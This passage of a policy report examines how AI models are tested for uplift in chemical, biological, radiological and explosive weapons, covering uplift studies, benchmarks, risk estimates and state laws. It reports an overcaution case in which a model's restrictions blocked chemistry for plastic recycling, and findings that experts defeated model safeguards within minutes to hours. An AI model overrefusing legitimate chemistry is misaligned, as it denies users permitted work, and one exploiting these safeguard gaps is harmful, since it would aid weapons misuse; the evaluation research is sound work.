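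The radiological result is the strongest evidence against using biology as a proxy. Of the four exercises, the biological one gave the least cause for concern, so a developer that had run only that exercise would have missed the material uplift in the radiological field, the only field where it appeared. Amazon found the uplift, added training data and updated its filters. When the researchers tested the model again, it no longer exceeded their thresholds. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each field independently.

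That is a reasonable conclusion, but the study did not directly test whether virus tests can stand in for the others. Its biological scenario used a bacterium that does not normally spread between people, and a pandemic virus might have produced a higher or lower result. Amazon did publish a result for a non-transmissible agent, though, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards do not include one.

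The four fields are also hard to compare. Each had its own scenario, participants and panel of 11 or 12 technical experts. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material rather than making a weapon, and its imaginary attacker had ten times the budget of the others. If the chemists marked more generously than the biologists, that alone could explain much of the gap between 69% and 19%. The researchers could have checked for this by having each panel mark sample guidance of known quality.

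On the study's measure of reliability, a verdict can depend on the threshold the researchers use. They based each field's threshold on past plots. About 55% of chemical plotters who meant to release an agent had done so, compared with about 7% of radiological plotters. On the more cautious panel's scores, the experts gave chemical plans made with the model an average 11% chance of leading to a release, and radiological plans a 23% chance. The chemical plans therefore fell short and the radiological plans passed, but the chemical plans would also have passed under the radiological threshold.

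A "no" in the table's last column doesn't mean the uplift was zero, either. In the chemical exercise, the researchers compared 45 people who had the model from the start with 92 who had planned without it. Suppose, for illustration, that plans typically differ from the average by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and that the researchers corrected for 30 comparisons. A difference between the groups would then need to reach about 11 points to count as significant. If the model really added 10 points, the measured difference would reach that threshold only about one time in three, and the model would still have to pass the test on the revised plans.

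There was some sign of uplift in chemistry. When participants revised their chemical plans with the model, the non-scientific parts improved by nearly enough to count as material. But nobody revised without the model, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the model.

Krishna and colleagues appear to describe the same study. They identify the model as Nova 2.0 Lite and report nearly 800 participants, a larger figure that may include people whose plans the researchers could not use. Neither account covers explosives, so the best evidence that uplift differs between weapons leaves out one of the three classes that Hersman and Nelson want tested separately.

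### Which ability arrives first

Early warning depends on the order in which abilities appear. The strongest evidence that biology comes first is from Britain's AISI, which had tested more than 30 systems by the time it published its trends report on 18 December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

AISI has a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions for each of two subjects, biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts, and by 2025 the best were about 60% above them. In its summary, AISI describes models as far past doctoral level in biology, "with chemistry fast catching up". This supports two claims in favor of the proxy, that models improve in both subjects together and that they are further ahead in biology.

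But biology's lead may be partly due to differences in the experts' scores. If a model answered 45% of the questions correctly on both sets, its score would be 18% higher than the biologists' and 6% lower than the chemists', so it would appear to be ahead in biology. On AISI's questions about failed experiments, the experts scored higher in biology (44%) than in chemistry (38%), so a model with equal scores on those would appear to be ahead in chemistry.

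Some of the evidence behind AISI's joint results is also purely biological. AISI reports that models first wrote feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and it confirmed some of them in a real laboratory, but it describes the tasks as biology procedures. Its most direct evidence of uplift is about viruses. The odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used a model as for those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

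AISI gives no equivalent figure for chemistry. Its virology result and Amazon's finding of no material uplift with a bacterium are consistent with models gaining dangerous ability with viruses first. But the two studies used different tasks and scoring, so the contrast could have other causes.

Other evidence suggests that models' abilities in chemistry have not lagged behind those in biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that by July 2025 several models scored above 70% on a test of chemical-weapons knowledge, and the best reached 79.4%, compared with 43.3% for experts. Amazon's experts also gave the model far more expert-level ratings in chemistry than in biology. Models seem stronger in biology on AISI's general science questions, but stronger in chemistry on some measures more closely related to weapons.

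Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds that cover both biology and chemistry, and they already treat their strongest models as past the lower one. At that level, a virus test can no longer serve as an early warning about chemistry, because the companies already assume that the models might help with chemical weapons. It could still serve as one at the upper threshold, but only if models reach that threshold in biology first, and neither company has published evidence that they will.

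### One trigger for every safeguard

The case for relying on virus tests is strongest when they serve as a trigger, so that a developer protects against every kind of weapon as soon as a model does well on virus questions. The virus score then doesn't have to predict how good the model is at chemistry. A strict test makes sense for pandemic viruses because they could do so much harm. One test is also far cheaper than four, as Amazon's need for 67 experts suggests. And since general scientific ability tends to rise across subjects, a model that excels in virology probably warrants some caution in chemistry too.

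Virus tests can stand in for the others only if the safeguards also cover the other weapons, and AISI found that they often don't. Its experts took 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. AISI saw much less progress outside biological misuse, and the same model's safeguards could be far easier to defeat for other harmful requests than for biological ones. One reason it gives is that some monitoring systems cover only one category of misuse.

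*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* supports the same conclusion for chemistry. In mid-2025, it found that most of the models it tested refused fewer than 10% of harmful chemical requests, and it rated their protections as weaker than those in biology. Anthropic now runs filters for both chemical and biological weapons on its models. But a virus capability test can't show whether those filters work on chemical requests, so a developer that uses the virus score as a trigger still needs a separate safeguard evaluation for chemistry.

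Chemical misuse may also be harder to block without hindering ordinary users. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block in categories with few legitimate uses, and chemistry has many. If a developer added a broad filter because of a model's score on a virus test, the filter could stop students and industrial chemists from getting help with harmless work. The developer would then want to loosen the filter, but without a chemistry test it would have little idea which restrictions it could safely drop.

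Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the developer's main choice is whether to release the model at all. Meta released the Code World Model after concluding that it added no significant risk beyond that of open models already available. Here too, a developer could reach that conclusion about chemical weapons from virus scores alone only if those scores predicted chemical ability.

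Anthropic and OpenAI add extra protections to models that do well in biology, but these are aimed at chemical and biological weapons and cover very little related to explosives. A high virus score therefore gives no assurance of protection against bomb-making requests beyond the models' ordinary refusals.

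## How much harm should count

A developer could accept that a model's scores on virus tests don't reliably predict how much it could help with chemical weapons or explosives, and still spend most of its testing budget on viruses. A pandemic could kill far more people than any other attack a model might help with, so even a small chance of one may outweigh a much larger chance of a less deadly attack.

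### The argument from severity

Righetti (2025) quantifies this argument in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He cites research in which the average epidemic kills about 300,000 people, with a range of 10,000 to 100 million. If AI raised the yearly chance of an average epidemic by half a percentage point, expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the death toll) would rise by 1,500 a year. By contrast, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. Attacks with non-transmissible biological agents would reach 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten a year each killed over 100 people. Righetti doubts that this could happen, partly because societies would strengthen their defences after the first few attacks.

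Righetti allows one exception, anthrax, which is non-transmissible. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a very large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks only a group with at least moderate resources could plausibly carry out such an attack, so he leaves it out of his report, which is about individuals. But anyone who puts viruses first because of the harm they could do should, for the same reason, want to know how much a model could help such a group with anthrax.

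Most of Righetti's report is about estimating deaths from a test result. His model starts with the number of people who have the education and money to attempt an attack with a virus. It then estimates how many could succeed in a laboratory, how many would avoid being caught, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic and how many people would die. He applies it to a future AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by an individual or very small group rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

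Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti acknowledges that reading his reasoning first may have pulled their answers towards his. They were very uncertain, with a range of 550 to 250,000 for the higher figure. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would try and whether the virus would work.

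The method can be used for threats other than viruses. Risk analysts had already made similar calculations for improvised explosives and bombs on aircraft. Righetti writes that anthrax and state weapons programmes need separate analysis, and that the AI abilities he considers could also add to the risk from chemical weapons.

### What past attacks show

The first reply to the argument from severity is that other attacks are more common. Gupta and colleagues used a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by people and groups outside government to set some of the thresholds in Amazon's study. They counted only plots with an apparent intent to release something harmful.

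| Kind of plot | Plots | Agent actually used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Chemical plots were more than four times as common as biological ones, and only chemical plots caused 100 or more casualties. This doesn't show that a chemical plot is more likely than a biological one to cause that many. About 2.8% of the chemical plots did, and if each of the 89 biological plots had the same chance, there would still be a probability of about 8% that none of them did. The numbers are much better evidence that people attempt chemical attacks more often.

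Smaller attacks can also kill many people. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50 others, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. That one chemical attack killed more people than 50 years of biological terrorism, and the article suggests that the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds. A count of terrorist plots would leave out killings by governments. Righetti mentions that Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s.

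The database does not cover conventional explosives, so the table can't show how common bombings are by comparison. Righetti explains in a footnote that a terrorist who wanted to kill more than 100 people might not bother with a biological weapon, because they could use conventional explosives or hijack an aircraft. If a bomb is an easier way to kill 100 people, more attackers are likely to want help with bombs, which is a reason to find out how much help a model could give.

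People who prioritize viruses can rightly answer that the past is a poor guide to pandemics. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year would probably not appear in 50 years of records, and AI might make it more likely than it used to be. The record supports the claim that smaller attacks are more frequent, but it can't show that a deliberate pandemic is too unlikely to worry about.

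Hersman and Nelson's third reply is that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one. This is a conjecture, and they give no example of it and no estimate of how often it happens. The database gives a rough upper limit for chemical plots. It lists 387 chemical plots and 89 biological ones, so even if every biological plot had grown out of a different chemical plot, only 23% of the chemical plots would have led to a biological one. AI companies could test the idea better than outsiders can, by checking whether users who ask about chemical or explosive attacks later ask about biological ones more often than other users do.

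### An example with invented numbers

The two sides can be compared by multiplying three numbers for each kind of attack:

expected deaths due to AI = yearly probability × deaths per attack × share due to AI

The last term is the share of the risk that would disappear if AI models gave no help. All the figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Kind of attack (invented figures) | Yearly probability | Deaths per attack | Share due to AI | Expected deaths due to AI, per year |
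|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic virus | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Non-transmissible biological | 2% | 100 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Chemical | 10% | 50 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Explosive | 90% | 20 | 5% | 0.9 |

In this example, a bombing is 900 times as likely as a virus attack, but the virus accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths. The other three rows add up to 1.6 deaths a year, and the virus would match that total only if its probability were 125 times lower. Righetti's reviewers were very uncertain, but the bottom of their range was only about 15 times lower than their median. Frequency alone is therefore unlikely to overturn the argument from severity, although counting only deaths leaves out injuries and the wider disruption that Hersman and Nelson describe.

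The value of a test depends on both the size of the risk and what the developer would do differently after seeing the result. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a developer has never tested its model on chemistry. A first test has a 20% chance of leading it to strengthen its safeguards, and the stronger safeguards would prevent half of the 0.5 expected deaths a year in the chemical row. The test would save 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 expected deaths a year. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, so the test would be worth running if it cost less than about $400,000 a year. A set of questions that a computer can mark might well cost less than that, but an exercise like Amazon's chemical one, with 137 participants and a panel of experts, might cost more.

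Another virus test could easily prevent more deaths. With 200 expected deaths at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of prompting a similar improvement would prevent 0.1 deaths a year, twice as many as the chemistry test. But if a developer already treats its model as past a threshold and has switched on every safeguard that the threshold calls for, another virus test at that level changes nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI are in roughly this position at their lower thresholds. For them, a cheap chemistry test that showed where the filters were weak could do more good than another virus test, even though viruses remain the larger risk.

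### Where laws and studies draw the line

Laws and studies often set a casualty floor and cover only attacks above it. Amazon's study required each chemical, biological and radiological scenario to aim for at least 100 casualties. The biological scenario counted serious infections as casualties, and the radiological one counted people exposed to dangerous radiation, so a casualty is not necessarily a death. Gupta and colleagues note that other studies could define their scope differently, provided they specify it in advance.

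California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. The first is giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, as an analysis by the California State Assembly also sets out. Another is carrying out a cyberattack or certain other harmful acts without meaningful human oversight.

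California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but what appears to be an earlier version of the same bill, also analysed by the California State Assembly, set it at more than 100. New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act. Its original threshold was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a law firm's comparison of the two states, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amending bill on the New York State Senate website uses California's threshold. So does the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

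Whether the Tokyo attack would count depends on the threshold. It killed 14 people and severely injured 50, a total of 64, which is above California's current threshold but below the earlier one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets no minimum number of casualties for a risk to count. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale, so a company could include explosives, but the code doesn't name them.

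| Document | Level of harm | Weapons named | Are explosives named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues | Scenarios that aim for at least 100 casualties | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Same as California | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No |
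| EU code of practice | No casualty number | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No |

Company policies can set a much higher threshold. According to Righetti, OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, also leaves out explosives. It makes nine predictions about the first major attack of this kind and considers cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

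### How a floor can exclude a whole class

A casualty floor takes effect before anyone tests a model. Evaluators write scenarios only for attacks they expect to exceed it, then recruit participants and experts for those scenarios. If they decide that a class of weapon falls below the floor, they never measure how much a model helps with it, so even a large uplift would go unnoticed.

The classes that fall below the floor depend on whether evaluators apply it to the usual results of attacks, the attacker's goal or the worst plausible result. In the database behind Amazon's thresholds, 97% of chemical plots and every biological and radiological plot caused fewer than 100 casualties. A floor of 100 based on usual results would therefore exclude biology, including the pandemic viruses that worry developers most. Amazon avoided this by applying its floor to the hypothetical attacker's goal. A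 floor based on the worst plausible attack would also include biology. At 50 or 100 casualties, it would include explosives too, because they can kill more than 100 people, as Righetti accepts.

Explosives are therefore absent from Amazon's study and the two state laws because none of the three documents includes them in its list of weapons, not because of the harm threshold. If a chatbot gave someone expert help with a conventional bomb that killed 200 people, the death toll would be four times California's figure, but the help would not meet the law's weapons condition. Lowering the floor from 100 to 50 made no difference to that case. However, OpenAI's much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries could by itself exclude most bombings, along with chemical attacks on the scale of Tokyo.

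Setting some minimum level of harm is reasonable, because evaluators would otherwise have to consider every kind of assault and would soon run out of experts. A high minimum makes sense for a decision as serious as withholding a model, but it is harder to justify for a test that takes little effort and is meant to find out whether a problem exists.

The two state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped with 30 separate chemical attacks in a year and each killed 20 people, 600 people would die, but no attack would reach either law's casualty threshold.

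## Testing for help with chemical weapons

A developer testing a model on chemical weapons could write questions about each substance on a list of dangerous ones, but these would mostly measure what the model remembers. It could also test the model on abilities that chemists use at work, such as planning an experiment or explaining why one failed, which comes closer to measuring what someone could do with the model's help.

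### Substances or abilities

A test built on a list of known chemicals is a reasonable place to begin. Governments and the Chemical Weapons Convention already publish such lists, and anyone copying a past attack would probably start from a known chemical. OpenAI's lower threshold is also about known threats.

But no list can be complete, because the convention's ban extends beyond its own lists and chemists can alter a molecule in a huge number of ways. If a chemist can attach any of 20 groups of atoms at each of five positions on a molecule, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible results, though most would be harmless or impossible to make. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), a large public test, covers about 1,700 controlled chemicals, according to *A Safety Benchmark for Chemistry LLMs*, an online summary of it. Questions about listed chemicals do not measure a model's ability to reason about unlisted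 ones.

A high score on a list-based test can also exaggerate the danger. A model may know the toxic effects of every listed chemical because its training data included the reference books, yet be unable to help anyone in a laboratory.

Some abilities are not tied to any one substance. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a June 2026 announcement by OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one that an AI system had improved a reaction drug researchers rely on. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and a hypothesis, and Molecule.one's system turned the ideas into experiments and ran 10,080 reactions in an automated laboratory. Over two rounds, the average yield (the share of the possible product that a reaction actually gives) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Human chemists repeated some of the work by hand and got higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs of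 ingredients.

People also wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures and approved the experiments. The work was ordinary medical research and is not evidence of help with weapons. But it does show a model contributing to a cycle of proposing, testing and revising, which questions about named substances would not have detected.

Laboratory work also consists of steps that depend on each other. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 80% of the time, it will complete the task about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), assuming its mistakes are unrelated and nobody corrects them. *ChemInsight* (2026) measures this with 203 chemistry questions in 50 linked bundles that get harder as they go. Its scope score is the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and its depth score reflects how far the model gets through each bundle.

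The two scores can differ widely. If every bundle has four questions, a model that answers the first two in each bundle has a scope score of 50%, and so does a model that answers all four in half of the bundles. But the second model finishes half of the tasks, while the first finishes none. An evaluator needs the depth score to judge whether a model could guide a user through a whole task.

*ChemInsight* found low scores on both measures in November 2026 and called the models' chemistry unsatisfactory, although eight of the models were recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the same month, OpenAI published MedChemBench, a test of medicinal chemistry on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit. The two tests set different tasks and MedChemBench gives partial credit, so both results can be right. A threshold for "ability in chemistry"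 would therefore mean very little unless the developer specified the tasks.

### Pictures and instrument readings

Chemists draw molecules and identify substances from their instruments' charts. Much of their skill lies in noticing when a reading looks wrong. A text-only test doesn't measure these skills, so it could underrate a model that reads charts well or overrate one that has only learned about them from text.

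Success on MedChemBench can depend on reading a molecule's structure correctly. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes 99 problems from 117 papers and patents, in which models work from molecular drawings and experimental results. One problem requires assembling a molecule that contains a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra got it right in all ten attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and built a ring of only 15 atoms, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*.

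GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% overall, earning 95.4% of the credit for molecular structures but only about half for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical values for their properties. OpenAI had the models answer once, without tools or feedback, and could not rule out that their training data included the published results. The company accepts that the scores don't establish whether a model can discover a drug, and they are even weaker evidence about whether it can help with weapons.

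Even so, one reason to look at medical tests is that AI systems for designing medicines could be redirected towards toxic aims, according to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025). Those systems were specialised design tools, though, and a chatbot may not have the same abilities.

Amazon has tested models on a set of chemical images. This can at least measure whether a model recognises what a picture shows, which is easier than working out what a surprising reading means for an experiment. *ChemArgus* (2026), a test of laboratory chemistry that includes images, criticises earlier chemistry tests for marking only the final answer, which shows that a model went wrong but not where. The location of the error matters in a weapons evaluation because a user with some training might fix a slip in arithmetic but might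 never notice a mistaken assumption at the start.

### What the public tests measure

Meta, Amazon and Reflection all used WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them. Some questions cover explosives, so the total score mixes two classes of weapon. If, for example, a quarter of the questions concerned explosives, a model that got 80% of the chemical questions and 40% of the explosives questions right would score 70%. A model that got 60% of the chemical questions and all of the explosives questions right would score the same.

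Evaluators could fix this by labelling each question and reporting two scores, but smaller sets give less precise results. With 102 questions on explosives, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of more than nine points either way.

Developers don't all have to run the test in the same way, either. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection did not have the model write an answer. It compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the four letters and took the largest:

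predicted answer = the letter a, out of A, B, C and D, with the highest log p(a | question).

This method always produces an answer, so refusals cannot lower the score. But it gives the model no chance to write out its reasoning before choosing, so the score could understate what a reasoning model can do. Someone comparing Beam's score with another developer's would need to know whether both scores came from this method.

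WMDP-Chem is most useful when a model does badly, since a model that doesn't know the basic facts is unlikely to be much help. Strong models now score well above human experts, so their scores are seldom reassuring. The test is also public, so a developer may struggle to be sure that the questions and answers were not in the training data.

ChemBench is a broader test of chemistry, with thousands of questions. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* sorts them by topic, difficulty and the skill required (reasoning, calculation, knowledge or intuition), and compares models' scores with those of surveyed chemists. Some of the questions concern toxicity and safety. A good score on those shows that a model knows what is dangerous. Laboratory workers need the same knowledge to avoid accidents, so the score is only weak evidence that a model could help with weapons.

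Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that models beat human chemists in every topic on an early version of ChemBench, but could not reliably reason about chemistry or judge how well they had done. Experts can allow for a model's confident mistakes, but beginners usually can't, so a beginner could get much more help from one model than from another with the same score if only the first indicates which of its answers are unreliable.

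*ChemSafetyBench* has more than 30,000 items on the properties of chemicals, whether a use is permitted, and how to make them. In one of its examples, a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous pesticide is safe. In another, a model wrongly says that someone may transport dynamite. Both mistakes could cause an accident, and a better-informed model would make fewer of them. But for the items on making chemicals, a correct and detailed answer may be the dangerous one, so an average over all three kinds of item would be impossible to interpret.

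The marking could also penalise ordinary chemistry, because many everyday laboratory chemicals carry hazard warnings. According to *A Safety Benchmark for Chemistry LLMs*, another AI model, GPT-4o, extracts the chemical names from an answer, looks up their official hazard classes and rates the answer's safety from 1 to 10. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* treats the benchmark's findings as provisional because it had not passed peer review, but agrees that chemistry needs its own safety tests.

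SOSBench measures safeguards in six scientific fields, using 3,000 requests based on regulations. If the requests were divided evenly, 500 would be about chemistry. That may be enough to compare refusal rates between models, but SOSBench does not measure capability.

*SciHazard* (2026) argues that existing tests of this kind measure factual recall and have little to do with how people would misuse a model in practice. It introduces a test that combines hazardous subjects with the different stages of misuse, across 12 disciplines. The broader coverage is an improvement for an overview of scientific risks, but an evaluator interested in chemical weapons would still need separate results for chemistry.

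### DualChem

Scale AI, which builds data sets and evaluations for AI developers, published the most relevant new test, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. It is the first result of Scale's research agreement with a US government centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them.

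Chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions cover everyday laboratory subjects, from designing molecules to managing information. None is openly malicious. Each might come from a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful aims, much like the swimming-pool attendant's question about chlorine.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. FedScoop quotes Sehwag, who led the research, describing this as the help a "novice" can get. The participants were not novices in the ordinary sense, but they fit Anthropic's CB-1 threshold fairly well because it concerns people with about that much training.

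A gain of 16 points is large if it is reliable. The announcement does not give the number of participants, so readers cannot work out the margin of error. Suppose 20 people worked with a model and 20 without, and individual scores typically differed from their group's average by 15 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 7 to 25 points, so the model would clearly have helped, but by an uncertain amount.

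The result also depends on what the participants without a model were allowed to use. FedScoop defines uplift as assistance beyond what a person already knows, which is a looser standard than a comparison with web search. If those participants had only their own knowledge, a search engine could have given them some of the 16 points.

People using a model scored about as well as the average model on its own, and well below the best one. If they used one of the best models, they would have scored higher by copying its answers. They may have used a weaker model, asked poor questions or distrusted good answers. These explanations have different implications for risk, because users can learn to ask better questions and developers keep releasing stronger models.

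The models often identified a question as potentially harmful and then answered it anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between recognising the risk and refusing. Answering anyway isn't always a failure, because most people who ask an ordinary laboratory question have harmless reasons, and a model that refused every question with a conceivable misuse would be useless to chemists.

A more worrying finding is that models did not refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, which Sehwag told FedScoop is the pattern researchers would expect. Although the models often recognized that a subject was sensitive, their ratings of how serious the risks were agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

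Questions like these are safer to write and share than questions about weapons. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't do ordinary laboratory chemistry probably can't help much with harder and more dangerous work that relies on the same skills. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the model has skills a weapon-maker might use, but students and industrial chemists use them too. Whether the model would get someone closer to a weapon also depends on practical obstacles outside the conversation, and in Amazon's study, highly rated chemical guidance produced no material uplift.

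Researchers could strengthen the evidence for the link by giving the same series of models both DualChem and a restricted test that specialists mark. If scores on both tests rose together, evaluators could use DualChem for routine checks and reserve the specialist-marked test for models near a threshold.

### What a chemical suite would contain

Most of a chemical suite could consist of surrogate tasks, which are harmless but draw on the skills a dangerous task would need. MedChemBench and DualChem already contain suitable kinds of problems. Scale AI's *SciPredict* offers another design, in which models predict the results of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models see only a description of each experiment, which experts have separated from its outcome.

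Scale AI can also supply or withhold the background knowledge that an expert considers helpful. If a model fails without that knowledge and succeeds with it, the model lacked facts that a user could look up. If it fails both times, the problem is more likely its reasoning. A chemical test suite could use the same comparison to test whether a model's limits would hold back a user who had good reference material.

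Every experiment in the set comes from a paper that first appeared online after 31 March 2025, so that models would not have been trained on the result. This protection becomes less effective as developers train new models on newer papers, so evaluators would have to replace the experiments regularly or obtain unpublished results.

A suite should also test whether a model can recognise hazards in unfamiliar cases. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests this for accidents. In one example, a technician mixes chemicals that give off toxic gas near a stack of cardboard boxes. The model identifies that the boxes could block an escape but misses the gas. A test for misuse would need to include chemicals that appear on no official list. It would also need harmless chemicals that look similar, because otherwise a model could do well by treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous.

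Hazard recognition can count for or against a model. A model that recognises an unlisted hazard can warn a careless student or refuse a suspicious request, but the same knowledge could help someone who wants to exploit the hazard. Evaluators should therefore report hazard recognition beside the safeguard results, since it is reassuring only if the model also warns or refuses when it should.

Human experts would have to mark the most sensitive answers, under restricted access. Controlling the questions isn't enough, because a harmless question can still produce an answer that nobody should circulate. *SciHazard* argues that automated markers lack the expertise for specialised science and rely on superficial features of the text. It proposes an automated method that looks up relevant information as it marks, and reports that the method's scores agree with experts' scores more closely than those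 of other methods.

*ChemExplain* (2026) gives some idea of how well a chemistry test can hold up under expert review. Eight chemists, five of them faculty members, answered a sample of 600 questions without seeing the official answers. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions. Fewer than five did on the other 36 or so, even though all the questions had passed an automated screening. The chemists and an AI model also agreed closely when they rated the questions' quality, so software could help evaluators remove bad questions. However, three chemists in Anthropic's red-teaming disagreed widely on a different task, judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

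Finally, the suite has to count refusals of legitimate work, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of dangerous requests. *Forbidden Science* (2025) describes a case from early 2025 in which Anthropic's restrictions blocked any discussion of chemical methods for recycling plastic. Current models may behave differently, but the case shows how a rule against dangerous chemistry can also stop useful environmental work.

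*The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can tell legitimate chemistry requests from illegitimate ones while staying useful, and *SciHazard* includes 600 questions to detect excessive refusal. A chemical suite could pair each worrying request with a legitimate one on the same subject and report the refusal rates separately, because the overall rate doesn't show whether a model distinguishes between the two. For example, a model that refuses 38% of the worrying requests and 2% of the legitimate ones has the same overall rate as a model that refuses 20% of both.

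For safeguards in general, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already scores chemical and biological misuse separately for 54 models. In its three newest reports with both scores, chemical safeguards held up slightly better than biological ones. These results are more encouraging than the 2025 findings from AISI and other evaluators.

Models connected to automated laboratories need further testing. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* recommends separating what a model can propose from what it has permission to do. The laboratory would check users' identities, restrict which chemicals are available, keep records and have an emergency stop that works independently of the model. Evaluators would have to test the whole laboratory system, because a model that refuses reliably in a chat window could still be connected to a poorly protected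 laboratory.

### Testing models as help for inspectors

All of these tests check whether a model could help an attacker or harm its user. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an essay on a Substack about open-source intelligence, proposes testing how well models could help analysts detect secret chemical weapons programmes, for example by sorting through customs records, satellite images and company filings. The essay argues that no existing chemical test measures this ability.

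The essay relies on the OPCW's March 2026 report on AI, which it calls the first acknowledgement at treaty level that using biology as a proxy has drawbacks. Its evidence for that reading is weak. The commentary it cites on this point dates from November 2025, but CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* dates the report to 3 March 2026, so the commentary cannot show what the finished report concluded.

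The OPCW's interest in AI was broader than testing. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records that its working group on AI met in September 2025, and a presentation by OPCW (2026) lists the report's main subjects: AI's capabilities and limits, opportunities for the organisation, tools that could add to its own abilities, responsible use, and "risks and indicators of misuse". None of these headings mentions evaluating AI models, but one of the group's questions was "what can be done now that was not possible before?", which is close to the question an uplift study is designed to answer.

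*Mind the Chemical Gap* proposes a detection test that mixes documented public cases with similar-looking innocent ones. Evaluators would measure recall (the share of real programmes that the model flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). They would also check calibration. If the model gives many cases a 70% probability of being real programmes, about 70% of them should be real.

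Precision depends heavily on the mix of real and innocent cases. In this example with invented numbers, the model flags 90% of real programmes and 5% of innocent cases in both mixes.

| | Balanced test | More realistic caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Real programmes | 100 | 10 |
| Innocent cases | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real programmes flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent cases flagged | 5 | 50 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

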